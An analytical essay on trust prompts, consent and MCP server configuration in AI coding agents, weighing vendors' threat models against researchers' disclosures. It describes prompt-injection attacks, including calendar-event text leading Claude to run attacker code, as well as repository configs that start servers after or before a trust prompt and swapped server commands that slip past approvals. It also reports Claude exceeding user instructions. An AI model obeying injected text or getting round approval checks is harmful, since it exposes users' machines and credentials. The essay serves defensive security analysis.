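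An attack on the Windsurf editor needed no web form because its agent could edit the file that lists the user's MCP servers. In OX's demonstration, a user copies a prompt from an attacker's website, which serves hidden instructions when Windsurf fetches the site. The agent then adds a server to the file, and Windsurf starts the server without asking the user. OX calls this a zero-click attack, though the user has to visit the site and copy the prompt.

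Cursor, a competing editor, had disclosed a similar chain in its own product. According to Cantina, Cursor fixed it by stopping the agent from writing to such files without approval. Flyingpenguin reports that when OX later raised the general issue, Cursor answered that the behaviour was by design because the user must accept the edit. These positions are consistent because Cursor promises that a person will approve each new server, and an attack breaks that promise only if it avoids the approval.

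Malicious servers in marketplaces are a different problem, although OX counts them as another form of the same vulnerability. A user who installs a malicious server intends to run it, and the correct command starts it. Restricting commands would do little against it, because the harmful code is in the server itself.

By contrast, an older flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects agents to remote MCP servers, is a vulnerability by almost any definition. 8kSec explains that mcp-remote mishandled a web address supplied by the remote server, so a malicious server could run commands on the user's machine (CVE-2025-6514). Connecting to a remote server does not normally let its operator run programs on the user's machine. In OX's cases, the field was always meant to hold a command, and the mistake was letting the wrong person fill it in.

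### The LayerX dispute

Claude Desktop Extensions are MCP servers that users can install with one click in Anthropic's desktop app. They run without a sandbox. LayerX, a browser security vendor, reported in February 2026 that text in a calendar could lead one of them to run an attacker's code.

LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes an attack on users who have both connected Google Calendar and installed an extension that can run commands. The user asks Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it for me". One event contains instructions to download some code and run it. Claude treats these instructions as the task and uses the other extension to carry them out. The researchers hid nothing in the event and used no special phrasing.

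LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and said it affected more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions. LayerX does not say how many of those users had both a calendar connection and an extension that runs commands.

Anthropic told LayerX that the problem "falls outside our current threat model". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, the company reasoned that users configure local MCP servers themselves and grant them permissions. A spokesperson added that for the attack to work, someone must have intentionally installed these tools and "granted permission to run them without prompts". The company advised people to be as careful with MCP servers as with other third-party software.

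CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not dispute the facts. LayerX's claim that no confirmation prompt appears is compatible with Anthropic's reply that the user had switched the prompts off earlier. With prompts on, the user could have seen the command and refused it, and Anthropic can reasonably say that it respected the user's choice.

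But Anthropic's advice addresses the wrong danger. A careful user could have read every line of the extension that ran the command and found nothing malicious, because the instructions came from whoever wrote the calendar event. If a calendar program ran the text of invitations as commands, its maker would be unlikely to respond by telling users to choose their software more carefully.

The best defence of Anthropic's position is that the user let Claude decide what to do, and Claude made a bad decision. On this view the incident is a failure of the model, which Anthropic can try to reduce through training, and it remains open whether the application broke any guarantee. Anthropic's reply extends the user's permission to any text the model decides to act on, whereas OpenClaw's maintainers denied the model the operator's authority.

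LayerX overstates its case when it says there is no legitimate reason to pass calendar data to a program that runs commands without informed consent. A developer may well write "run the backup" in a calendar and want the agent to do it. An application that blocked every such transfer would block work that some people installed it for. Roy Paz, who led the research at LayerX, told Infosecurity Magazine that the industry needs a "shared responsibility" model, which would specify who must secure each layer of an AI tool.

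### Who influences the action

Both disputes are easier to judge if we ask who can influence the command or action and whether the user knowingly gave them that power.

If a developer writes a configuration file by hand and enters a command that deletes files, the agent deletes them, just as a terminal would. This is not a vulnerability, because only the developer influenced the command, and the developer knew what the field was for. Anthropic's description of stdio as a secure default fits this case well. It does not fit when something else can write to the file, as Windsurf's agent could, or when the file comes with a project that the developer downloaded.

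The risk from a web form depends on who can open it. On a laptop where only the owner can open the page, the form is another way to edit the configuration file. On a public server, a visitor chooses the command and the operator bears the consequences. Requiring a login doesn't establish that a visitor is allowed to run commands. Letta's customers had accounts, but the company had given them permission to connect remote servers, not to run programs on its machines. On a server with several users, "the user" in the test therefore has to mean the person whose machine and data are at risk.

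Text that an agent reads is the hardest of the three, because the user wants it to have some influence. Someone who asks an agent to fix a bug expects the bug report to affect which files the agent changes, but not to make it install a new MCP server. The test is clear for actions that drastic, since no user knowingly gives the author of a web page the power to start programs. It is much less decisive when a report steers the agent towards a poor but plausible change to the code. In such cases, the agent's maker has to decide which actions outside text may influence and which need an instruction from the user.

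The word "knowingly" also implies more than a click. The MCP specification, as reproduced in *MCP What are Security and Trust & Safety principles in specification?* (2025), requires that users "explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". LayerX's hypothetical victim had agreed to let commands run without prompts, but probably did not understand that this included commands from anyone who could add an event to the calendar. Anthropic's reply therefore establishes the user's consent but not the understanding that the specification also requires.

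### Fixing the protocol or fixing each product

Anthropic's position leaves integrators, the developers who build a protocol into a product, to decide who may set the command. OX therefore went through more than 30 separate disclosures for what it regards as one root cause, and most of the products on its list still had no patch at the end. A change in the official kits, which exist for ten programming languages, would have reached many of these products through a routine update. The US National Security Agency warned in 2026 that adoption of MCP had outpaced its security model, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*. Rapid adoption makes it more likely that inexperienced integrators will repeat a known mistake.

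However, the kit lacks the information that the test requires, because it receives the same text whether the command came from the owner's file or a stranger's web request. Only the integrator's code has that information. Defenders of the current design also value flexibility. They argue that a universal standard should avoid strict limits on what developers can execute, according to *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*.

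A list of permitted programs in the kit would have another weakness, because many MCP servers start through general-purpose programs such as Python or npx, which downloads and runs npm packages. Leaving these programs off the list would break those servers, but including them would allow almost anything to run. The failure of Flowise's filter shows, as OX says, that filtering in each product fails. It also counts against the simplest version of OX's own proposal, because Flowise's filter was a list of permitted commands.

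Cantina recommends a stricter design, in which the user picks an approved server by its identifier and the platform looks up the complete command, including the arguments. This would have stopped the attack on Flowise, because the attacker could not have added an argument. The design suits a company that runs a web service with a fixed set of tools, but it would frustrate a developer who writes a new MCP server every week and wants to run it immediately.

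OX's suggestion of an explicit setting to allow arbitrary commands would be easy to add and has the strongest case. It would not protect products whose developers turned it on, and desktop agents would probably all do so because their users write their own commands. But web developers would have to consider why their products need it. Letta's code accepted a type of connection that its interface never offered, which is the kind of oversight such a setting might expose.

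The MCP project has instead set requirements for the agent programs. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025), a proposal the project adopted, requires programs that install local servers with one click to show the full command with a warning and wait for the user's approval. The rule leaves the protocol's messages unchanged, so existing servers keep working. Delimarsky concedes that users may approve malicious commands anyway and that some programs may implement the check incorrectly.

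Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and that people pay less attention as prompts accumulate. Many of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure does not measure how often users approve an attack. Anthropic nevertheless calls relying on these approvals "fallible", and its engineers have turned to limiting the damage an agent can do, mainly with sandboxes.

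A consent dialog protects the owner of a laptop because the owner sees it, but on an exposed server running a product like LangFlow, the dialog would appear in the attacker's browser, and the attacker would click "approve". The integrator of such a product therefore has to refuse the request on the server, regardless of any changes to the protocol.

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can still make the dangerous option conspicuous and the safe one easy. They no longer answer only to Anthropic, which has donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, and they include employees of Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and OpenAI. One of them, Caitie McCaffrey of Microsoft, said in the foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) that "no one protocol is going to solve all security challenges". The project's Security Interest Group nonetheless lists among its subjects the isolation of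 stdio processes and security defaults that would apply across all the kits.

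## What a user agrees to in a trust prompt

When a developer starts Claude Code in an unfamiliar folder, they see a dialog about whether to trust it. If code from the folder runs before they answer, Anthropic treats that as a vulnerability in Claude Code. If it runs after they press Enter on "Yes", Anthropic considers the developer to have agreed to it. In these threat models, consent moves responsibility for a risk from the software's maker to the user. The exclusion argument relies on this consent for its premise that the user chose to run the code.

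A software maker can reject a vulnerability report because the user clicked "Yes", but the click does not show that the user accepted the risk. To accept it, the user has to know which programs will run and what they can access. Someone who expects a program to stay inside one folder, for example, has accepted a smaller risk than the real one. Users also need a way to refuse part of the request, or they will accept parts they don't want so they can continue working.

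Users who installed the formatting plugin came fairly close to this standard. They wanted a formatter, and Anthropic's documentation warned that the plugin's hook would run with their privileges. A developer who has just cloned a stranger's repository is in a worse position, because they may be opening it to find out what it contains.

### The TrustFall study

Utevsky studied this situation in *TrustFall*, published by the security vendor Adversa AI in May 2026. He built a repository containing two small configuration files. One defined a local MCP server and the command to start it, and the other approved that server in advance. When a developer opened the repository in Claude Code and accepted the folder prompt, the server started immediately with the developer's full privileges, before the model had done anything. The whole program could fit inside the configuration file, so a reviewer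 looking for suspicious scripts would find none.

Claude Code normally asks the user separately to approve a project's MCP servers. A setting in the second file in effect approved them in advance, when that approval should have come from the user. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), a report from the security company Check Point, explains that such a setting exists so that everyone who clones a team's project gets the same database or GitHub connections without setting them up by hand.

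Utevsky then tried the attack on three other command-line agents. In all four, accepting the folder prompt was enough to start the project's servers, and the prompt highlighted the answer that granted trust.

| Agent | Prompt mentions MCP servers | Prompt lists each server | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | No | No | Yes, trust |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Yes | Yes, by name | Trust |
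| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI (GitHub) | No | No | Yes |

Gemini CLI's prompt came closest to showing users what would run. According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, it also lists the project's hooks, skills and custom commands, and flags settings that approve tools automatically or switch off the sandbox. A user who refuses can still work in a restricted mode that connects to no MCP servers. But the feature is off by default, according to Google's documentation, so users who have not turned it on would see no prompt. A list of names also has limited value when the attacker picks the names, as in Utevsky's example, where the server was called "linter".

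Claude Code's trust prompt disclosed more before version 2.1. It warned that the project's MCP configuration could execute code and let the user trust the folder with MCP servers disabled. The later prompt reads, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and adds that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". It has no option to trust the folder with MCP servers disabled.

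The word "here" is the weakest part of the new text because an MCP server can read anything the user's account can, including private keys, cloud credentials and other projects. A developer who takes the sentence literally will underestimate what the server can access. Based on the study's evidence, the prompt in Claude Code 2.1.129 met none of the three conditions for accepting the risk. It did tell users that files might be executed, which is roughly what they need to know if they plan to build and run the project anyway.

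VS Code handles refusal better, because a developer can read the code in a folder before deciding whether to trust it. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* describes a Restricted Mode in which the folder is open but its tasks don't run. Trying to open a terminal brings up the trust prompt, and cancelling it leaves the developer in Restricted Mode. The same trust decision applies to MCP servers defined in the folder, and Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* advises people to review those definitions before they grant trust.

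### Anthropic's position and Adversa's concession

Anthropic declined the TrustFall report as outside its threat model. According to Adversa, Anthropic replied that the trust dialog is the security boundary for all project-level configuration, and that a user who accepts it consents to everything in that configuration, including the MCP servers and the settings that approve them. Help Net Security asked Anthropic for comment for its article *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* but had no answer by publication, so the public account of Anthropic's position comes mainly from Adversa, its critic.

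Adversa did not dispute the boundary. "The boundary they have drawn is theirs to define," Utevsky wrote. The remaining complaint was that users did not know what they were agreeing to. Both sides accept that the server started after the user said yes, and that Anthropic never promised to stop it at that point. Anthropic can therefore deny that the report describes a vulnerability without showing that anyone understood the dialog.

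The generic wording is defensible because someone who trusts a project will usually install its dependencies and run its tests, and a malicious author could hide the same code in either place. A warning about MCP servers would protect them from only one of several routes. This argument is weaker for people who use an agent to inspect unfamiliar code, because they have to decide whether to trust the project before the agent can help them judge it.

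Adversa found the same behaviour in all four agents and concluded that it was an industry convention that no single vendor could fix. Anthropic's choice therefore looks ordinary, but the fact that vendors share a convention doesn't show that users understand it.

### Code that runs before the answer

Anthropic has responded differently when code ran before the user accepted the trust prompt. In September 2025, Donenfeld and Vanunu reported that a repository could approve its own MCP servers and have them start as soon as the developer launched Claude Code. In their demonstration, a calculator, chosen as a harmless payload, opened on top of the unanswered trust dialog. Anthropic fixed the flaw within three weeks and published it as CVE-2025-59536. The entry in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, describes code that ran "before the user accepted the startup trust dialog".

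The Check Point researchers later found that a project could also redirect Claude Code's traffic to an attacker's server. Claude Code contacted that server before the user answered the dialog and included the user's API key, the credential that identifies the account to bill, in every request. Anthropic fixed this by blocking all network traffic until the user accepts.

Sonar, which sells code-analysis tools, found a less obvious way for a repository to run code before the trust dialog appears. In *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, Nizry recorded what Claude Code did before showing the dialog and noticed that it ran Git to check the state of the folder. A repository's local Git configuration can name helper programs for Git to run, so this check could start an attacker's program. Anthropic removed the check in version 2.0.34, but version 2.0.50 still ran five other Git commands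 before the dialog, and Nizry found a way to exploit one of them. Two kinds of Claude Code setting, one for hooks and one for a script that supplies the API key, could also run commands before the dialog. Version 2.0.71 fixed all of these problems in December 2025.

Nizry points to earlier flaws of the same kind in Visual Studio Code and the JetBrains editors, where a Git status check let a project's code run before the user had trusted the folder.

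A fourth flaw let a project make Claude Code skip the trust dialog by setting the permission mode, which controls when Claude Code asks before acting, to a particular value. According to Crosley's personal blog, Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.53 by having Claude Code read the project's permission mode only after deciding whether to show the dialog.

### Why one moment decides the classification

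CVE-2025-59536 and TrustFall use the same configuration files to start the same kind of program with the same privileges. Only CVE-2025-59536 is a vulnerability, because in TrustFall the user accepts the trust prompt by pressing Enter.

There are reasons to distinguish code that runs before the user answers the trust prompt from code that runs after. A developer who starts an agent in a folder has not yet decided to run anything the folder contains, so code that runs anyway gives the repository's author a power that nobody granted. Once the developer has answered, the exclusion argument applies, at least in its narrow form. The order of events is also easy to establish. Nizry could do so with a log of commands, whereas judging whether consent was informed requires finding out what a particular user understood, and two users may understand the same dialog differently.

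If a rule only forbids running code before the user accepts the trust prompt, a maker can fix a vulnerability by delaying the harmful step until after acceptance. After the fix for CVE-2025-59536, a repository could still approve its own servers, and they started once the user pressed Enter at the prompt. This helps developers who read the prompt and refuse, but changes almost nothing for those who always press Enter.

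Anthropic has not always applied the rule strictly, either. In July 2025, Donenfeld and Vanunu reported that a project's hooks ran without further confirmation after the user clicked "Yes, proceed". As in TrustFall, the user had already consented, but Anthropic still published a security advisory and wrote a clearer dialog that warned explicitly about commands in the MCP configuration. Version 2.1 appears to have later replaced that dialog.

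The two decisions can be reconciled. The 2025 dialog mentioned executing files "with your permission", so the researchers reasonably expected Claude Code to ask again before it ran a command. Running the hook broke that assurance, which the later text does not give. If this explains the different decisions, whether an attack counts as a vulnerability can depend on the wording of the prompt, and Adversa's objection to the word "here" deserves more weight than its complaint about missing detail.

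### The setting with a second warning

Adversa also argued that Anthropic guarded the less dangerous of two settings more carefully. At the time of the study, a project could set Claude Code to start in bypassPermissions mode, in which Claude uses its built-in tools without asking. If a project did this, Claude Code showed a second warning, in red, with "No, exit" as the default. It showed no second warning when a project approved all its own MCP servers.

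Anthropic replied that the settings operate on different surfaces, and that the extra warning was defence in depth on one surface and did not reveal a missing boundary on the other. Microsoft reasons similarly about Windows when it declines to treat User Account Control as a boundary. Adding an optional safeguard in one place does not commit a company to adding it everywhere. If it did, companies would have a reason to add fewer safeguards.

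The reply addresses the vulnerability claim but doesn't explain the design. Utevsky is right that a server is the more immediate danger, because it starts without the model deciding anything. bypassPermissions does harm only if Claude chooses a harmful action or is tricked into one. The claim that the server setting is "strictly more dangerous" goes too far, since Claude's shell commands can reach the same files. Even if the dangers were equal, a user who had just seen a red warning about one would probably assume the other was absent.

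Adversa wanted Claude Code to ignore these approvals when they come from inside a project, and to ask about each new server with refusal as the default. Utevsky's claim that there is no legitimate reason to commit the approvals to a repository overlooks the team set-up that Check Point described. Adversa's change would still be only a small inconvenience to teams, because each member could opt in once in their own settings. An organisation's administrator can already block the approvals on every machine, but Adversa's technology chief, Alex Polyakov, told Help Net Security that the company had not often seen this done.

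### Whether people read the prompts

A better dialog protects only people who pay attention to it. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they viewed repeated security warnings, and found a large drop in visual processing after the second exposure (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, 2015). Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better. Design seems to matter outside the laboratory too. Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings and found that people clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty site certificates but only 33% of Firefox's (*Alice in Warningland*, 2013).

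Figures for coding agents are less encouraging. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts Claude Code shows before individual actions, slightly more than the 93% the company reported earlier. Users also start a quarter of interactive sessions in bypassPermissions mode, where they see fewer prompts.

In a controlled experiment described in the same article, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and showed each of them one prompt with a clearly dangerous command partway through the session. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful than usual because they were working in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at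 risk. These low stakes don't easily explain the decline over a session, however, because they were the same throughout. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which supported its decision to let an automated classifier review most actions in place of the user.

These numbers describe permission prompts, which can appear dozens of times a day. A folder prompt appears once per project, so people may read it more carefully. Users do reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, though presumably more often because they dislike the plan than because they think it's unsafe.

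The classifier does little about TrustFall. It reviews the actions Claude tries to take, and a project's server starts before Claude takes any.

Anthropic's engineers hold the auto mode classifier to a stricter standard of consent than the company's threat model applies to users. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. In their example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not authorised Claude to overwrite the project's history. They describe the error as accepting "approval-shaped evidence" without checking that the approval covers the damage an action could do. By that standard, "Yes, I trust this folder" would not authorise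 a program that the dialog didn't mention.

### What has changed since May 2026

Anthropic has since made the prompts more informative. According to its current documentation, the startup dialog lists the permission rules and extra directories that a project would grant. Utevsky had identified permission rules as another way to run code silently. A user who moves a session into an untrusted folder sees a longer list, which also includes hooks and helper commands. Version 2.1.246, which Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026) covered in late August, added that list.

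Several steps that used to run before the user answered a trust prompt now run only afterward. In October and November, Anthropic changed a code-review command to check for trust before running Git. It also stopped directories that users add to a session from registering plugin marketplaces until the user has trusted those directories. One approval screen now blocks approval of any call the user cannot read in full, even if the only reason is that the terminal window is too small.

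Claude Code now treats the two settings Adversa compared even more differently. Since version 2.1.257, a project can no longer turn on bypassPermissions, according to Anthropic's settings guide. For MCP servers, Anthropic documents a separate approval prompt and says that Claude Code ignores a repository's approval of its own servers in an untrusted folder. This implies that the approval counts once the user trusts the folder, which is the behaviour TrustFall exploited. According to Anthropic's documentation, the startup dialog still does not list the servers that would start or the commands that would start them, and nobody sees the dialog in an unattended run.

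## How long an approval lasts when the code changes

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code saves the answer to its folder prompt for each directory, so a developer who accepts the prompt in January normally won't see it again for that folder. By August, colleagues may have merged hundreds of changes into the project, including some colleagues who may have joined after January. Whether the January approval covers their changes depends on what it is tied to.

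### Place, publisher and content

Place-based trust applies to a location, such as a folder or repository, and covers whatever that location contains from then on. The folder prompts in Claude Code and Gemini CLI work this way. The code editor Zed also remembers a trusted project between restarts.

Publisher-based trust covers everything a person or organisation releases, as with trusted extension publishers in Visual Studio Code. The host program identifies the publisher by an account or signing key, so it will also accept code from anyone who steals either.

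With content-based trust, an approval covers only one exact version of the code. The host program computes a hash of that version, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the code does, and stores it with the approval. If the code's hash no longer matches the stored one, the approval doesn't apply.

The wording of a prompt can hide what the user is agreeing to trust. When a user opens a folder in VS Code, Microsoft asks whether they trust "the authors", but the answer applies to the folder, so it also covers authors who join later. Some tools check the publisher and the content separately. Bernstein's *MCP server signing and supply-chain scan* lists one error for a signing key missing from the user's list of trusted publishers and another for files that don't match their recorded hash.

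The thief's release of the formatting plugin runs under place-based trust because it comes from the approved repository, and under publisher-based trust because the thief used the author's account. Content-based trust would stop it, as a pin in a plugin marketplace can, but each of the 1,000 developers would also have to approve the author's next legitimate release before running it.

### Checking first and using later

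In a "time-of-check to time-of-use" flaw, an attacker changes something after a program checks it but before the program uses it. In a classic case, a program with administrator rights checks that a user may write to a file and then opens it. Between the two steps, the user swaps the file for a link to a protected one.

The gap between a check and the use that relies on it may last a few milliseconds. *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, by Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI systems, applies the term "time-of-check to time-of-use" to coding agents, where the gap can last for years. The check is the user's answer to the folder trust prompt, and the use happens each time the agent starts afterward.

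The behaviour is a time-of-check flaw only if the user was approving the folder's contents. If the user was deciding whether to trust the repository as a whole, a new commit (a recorded set of changes) does not make that decision out of date. Mindgard and the agents' makers disagree about which of these the user approved, so calling the behaviour a time-of-check flaw assumes an answer to that question.

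### The Mindgard reports

In February 2026, Mindgard reported the same attack to the makers of three agents. A user trusts a project while its configuration is harmless. An attacker then puts a new command in the configuration through an ordinary commit, perhaps using a colleague's leaked access token. When the user downloads the latest changes and opens the agent, it runs the command without asking.

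In Claude Code, an attacker could keep the name of an MCP server the user had already approved and replace the command behind it. This worked because Claude Code displayed the server's command when it asked for approval but stored only the server's name. Belt, an independent researcher, describes the flaw in *MCP Config Swap* and confirmed it in versions 2.1.34 and 2.1.63. Mindgard found nine more ways for a changed project file to take effect in Claude Code without a new approval. Some leaked data or gave the model hidden instructions instead of running a command.

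In Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, a changed project file could start a server and influence the settings for the sandbox and permission prompts. Gemini CLI listed the project's MCP servers in its first prompt but loaded later changes silently.

None of the three companies treated the behaviour as a vulnerability. Anthropic closed the report as "Informative", OpenAI as "Informational / P5" and Google as "Won't Fix – Intended Behavior". According to Mindgard, Anthropic replied that trusting a workspace means trusting the repository's contents as they change, and that it expects users to rely on code review. OpenAI's reviewer said that the user had already trusted the repository, and that new prompts after every change could cause approval fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them. If several developer tools all added such prompts, users might have to approve the same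 change several times.

Anthropic also closed Belt's report as "Informative". According to Belt, the company reasoned that an attacker who can write to a project's MCP configuration already has significant trust within that project. This applies the exclusion argument to a repository instead of a computer. The argument has the same weakness here as in Chen's case of the shared installer folder, because write access to one place lets the attacker run code on many machines.

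Anthropic could fairly answer, as with the folder prompt, that the attacker could hide the same code in the project's tests. Putting it in the agent's configuration mainly lets it run earlier and less noticeably.

### A stranger's branch

Mindgard's attacker had to get a change into the branch (a separate line of changes) that the victim was already using. *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026), from the security training company Immersive Labs, describes an attacker who doesn't need anyone to accept the change.

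A maintainer trusted their own project in Claude Code months ago. A stranger now opens a pull request (a proposal to merge a branch into the project) that appears to fix a known bug. The maintainer switches the folder to that branch and opens Claude Code to help review it. The branch defines an MCP server named "playwright", after a common browser-testing tool, but the attacker chose its command. Claude Code runs the command before the maintainer types anything, even if nobody has signed in to an account.

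Anthropic told Immersive Labs that this was "working as designed". It said that trusting a folder also covers "content subsequently checked out into it, including other branches", and that a malicious branch or pull request in a trusted repository is "outside the threat model of the trust prompt".

Immersive Labs does not mention Claude Code's separate approval prompt for MCP servers in its account. A branch may be able to avoid that prompt by approving its own servers, as the TrustFall repository did.

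Anthropic's reply to Immersive Labs is harder to defend than its February reply to Mindgard, when the company could cite code review as the safeguard. In the Immersive Labs case, the maintainer opened the stranger's branch to review it, so nobody responsible for the project had accepted the code yet.

The maintainer could read the proposed changes on a website first, and Immersive Labs recommends checking the agent's configuration files before switching branches. That works for people who remember to do it every time. A new prompt would do little for maintainers who routinely run a contributor's tests on their own machines, because the contributor's code would run anyway. It would mostly help maintainers who want to read the code before running it.

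Immersive Labs accepts that Anthropic applied its threat model correctly but objects to the model itself. It argues that trusting a repository is a different decision from trusting every branch anyone proposes for it.

### What Cursor and Microsoft do

In its reply to Immersive Labs, Anthropic compared its approach to VS Code's Workspace Trust, which does not ask again when a user downloads changes or switches branches. The comparison is accurate but leaves out a second check in the same editor. Microsoft's *Add and manage MCP servers in VS Code* explains that when users add an MCP server to a workspace or change its configuration, they must confirm that they trust it before it starts. Users who start a server directly from the configuration file get no prompt, although they can at least see the command there.

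Cursor once had almost the same flaw that Belt found in Claude Code. In *CVE-2025-54136*, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) report that Cursor tied a user's approval of an MCP server to the server's name. The Check Point researchers had a user approve a harmless command, then replaced it with one that gave them remote access to the machine. The new command ran without a prompt each time the user opened the project.

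They told Cursor on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix in version 1.3 on 29 July. Any change to an MCP server's configuration, even an added space, now triggers a new approval prompt. According to Charikov and colleagues, the release notes didn't mention the flaw. But Cursor did publish an advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), that describes the flaw as "a vulnerability in Cursor AI".

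MITRE's public record of the flaw, *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), rates its severity at 7.2 out of 10. The attacker it describes can write to a branch the victim uses or to files on the victim's machine. Cursor therefore promised to defend its users against a malicious collaborator, whom Anthropic leaves out of its threat model.

Cursor's decision makes one part of Anthropic's position look awkward, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic made the wrong decision. Anthropic's documentation says that Claude Code asks users to approve a project's MCP servers "for security reasons". A user who approves a command shown in that prompt has agreed to that command, and would be surprised to learn that the approval covers any later command with the same name.

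Anthropic's best answer is that the server prompt is an extra safeguard inside a folder the user already trusts, like the red warning about bypassPermissions mode. That is consistent with its rule for folders, but it means users can't rely on the server prompt to show what will run later.

### Code review and approval fatigue

Anyone who works on a shared project already depends on its reviewers to catch malicious code anywhere in it. A new prompt would pass part of that job to each developer, many of whom know less about the change than the reviewer did. For a small team with careful reviewers, place-based trust is reasonable.

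Mindgard replies that a repository's contributors change over time. An approval that a colleague gave in January still covers changes made by a thief who steals an access token in March or a contractor who joins in July. Reviewers may also overlook one altered word in a pull request that changes forty files, particularly if they don't know that the word starts a program.

Mindgard also complains that users who trust a folder are not told that their answer covers every future commit by every future contributor. GitLab's instructions for connecting MCP servers describe a setting that approves "all current and future tools from this server". Equally plain wording in the folder prompt would answer the complaint without adding any prompts, although it would not protect anyone who accepted.

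Good evidence supports OpenAI's warning about approval fatigue, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated. How far the warning applies here depends on how often the new prompts would appear. Mindgard expects that most users would see none in an ordinary week, because projects rarely change their MCP servers or hooks after setup. This is plausible, but Mindgard offers no measurements. A maintainer who reviews many branches would see more prompts than most users, though an agent could remember every version the maintainer has approved and not prompt again when they return to the main branch.

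In both Codex and Gemini CLI, a hook can lose its trusted status when it changes. OpenAI's *Hooks* explains that Codex records trust against a hash of each hook's definition and skips a new or changed hook until the user has reviewed it. According to Google's *Gemini CLI hooks*, Gemini CLI treats a hook as new and untrusted if its name or command changes, "for example, via `git pull`", and warns the user before running it.

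Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) found that MCP servers in Codex get no such second review. Hooks and local MCP servers both run a command from the project with the user's privileges, so it is hard to see why fatigue would rule out the check for MCP servers but not for hooks.

The design of the check also matters. If hooks need review when Codex starts, it prints a warning and leaves them off, so a user who ignores the warning can't use them. Clicking through an ordinary prompt would run the code.

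### The proposed fix on a small project

Mindgard, Immersive Labs and Belt all propose hashing the configuration that can run code. Suppose three developers share a project with two MCP servers and one hook. The file `.mcp.json` defines a "db" server, which runs `tools/db_server.py` from the repository, and a "docs" server, which downloads and runs the latest release of an npm package. The file `.claude/settings.json` defines a hook that runs `scripts/format.sh` after every edit.

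When a developer approves the project, the agent computes a hash of each configuration file and stores both hashes outside the repository. At every start, it computes the hashes again and compares them with the stored ones. If they match, it starts the servers and enables the hook. If they differ, it does not apply the affected file, shows what changed and asks for a new approval. Mindgard suggests that it also show who made the change.

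An attacker with a stolen access token replaces the "db" server's command with one that downloads malware. When a colleague next fetches the changes and opens the agent, the hash of `.mcp.json` no longer matches, and the colleague sees the old and new commands side by side. The same comparison would have warned the maintainer in Immersive Labs' case.

If the attacker edits `tools/db_server.py` instead, both hashes still match, and the agent runs the altered script. Datadog Security Labs points out that Codex's check on hooks has this gap, because the hash covers the hook's definition but not the files it refers to. Google's check covers a hook's name and command, and Google's *Hooks on Gemini CLI* advises teams to keep their hook scripts in the repository, where a commit can change a script without changing the command that runs it. The thief who took over the formatting plugin likewise altered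 the bundled script and left the hook unchanged.

Mindgard's version of the fix would also hash the scripts that the configuration names. The table shows how the two versions would handle different changes to the project.

| Change after approval | Hash of the two configuration files | Hash of those files and the scripts they name |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker replaces the "db" server's command | New prompt | New prompt |
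| A stranger's branch adds a third server | New prompt | New prompt |
| An attacker alters `tools/db_server.py` | Missed | New prompt |
| An attacker alters a module that `db_server.py` loads | Missed | Missed |
| A thief publishes a malicious release of the "docs" package | Missed | Missed |
| A colleague adds a space to `.mcp.json` | Unnecessary prompt | Unnecessary prompt |
| A colleague fixes a bug in `tools/db_server.py` | No prompt | Unnecessary prompt |

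Including the scripts in the check catches one more attack but adds a prompt every time a colleague changes them. Mindgard's argument that prompts would be rare is strongest for configuration files, which seldom change, and gets weaker as the check covers more code. To catch the altered module as well, the agent would have to work out everything the script might load. Neither form of the check catches the malicious package release, because the configuration names the package without fixing its version.

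Asking for approval again because of a space is easy to avoid. Belt suggests hashing a server's actual settings, such as its command, arguments and environment, so that a change in layout would not trigger a new prompt.

A check that runs only at the start would also miss changes during a session. According to Anthropic, Claude Code watches its settings files and reloads them, including hooks, while it runs. A developer who switches branches mid-session could therefore load a stranger's hook after the check. The agent would need to repeat the check at each reload, which seems practical because Claude Code already detects these changes.

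Deciding which settings count as executable is harder. Datadog's researchers used a project's Claude Code settings to change PATH, the list of folders where the system looks for programs. When Claude Code tried to run Git at startup, it ran a program from the repository instead. Hashing the settings file would reveal the change to PATH. But if the team had already approved a PATH that included a folder in the repository, an attacker would only have to put a program named `git` there.

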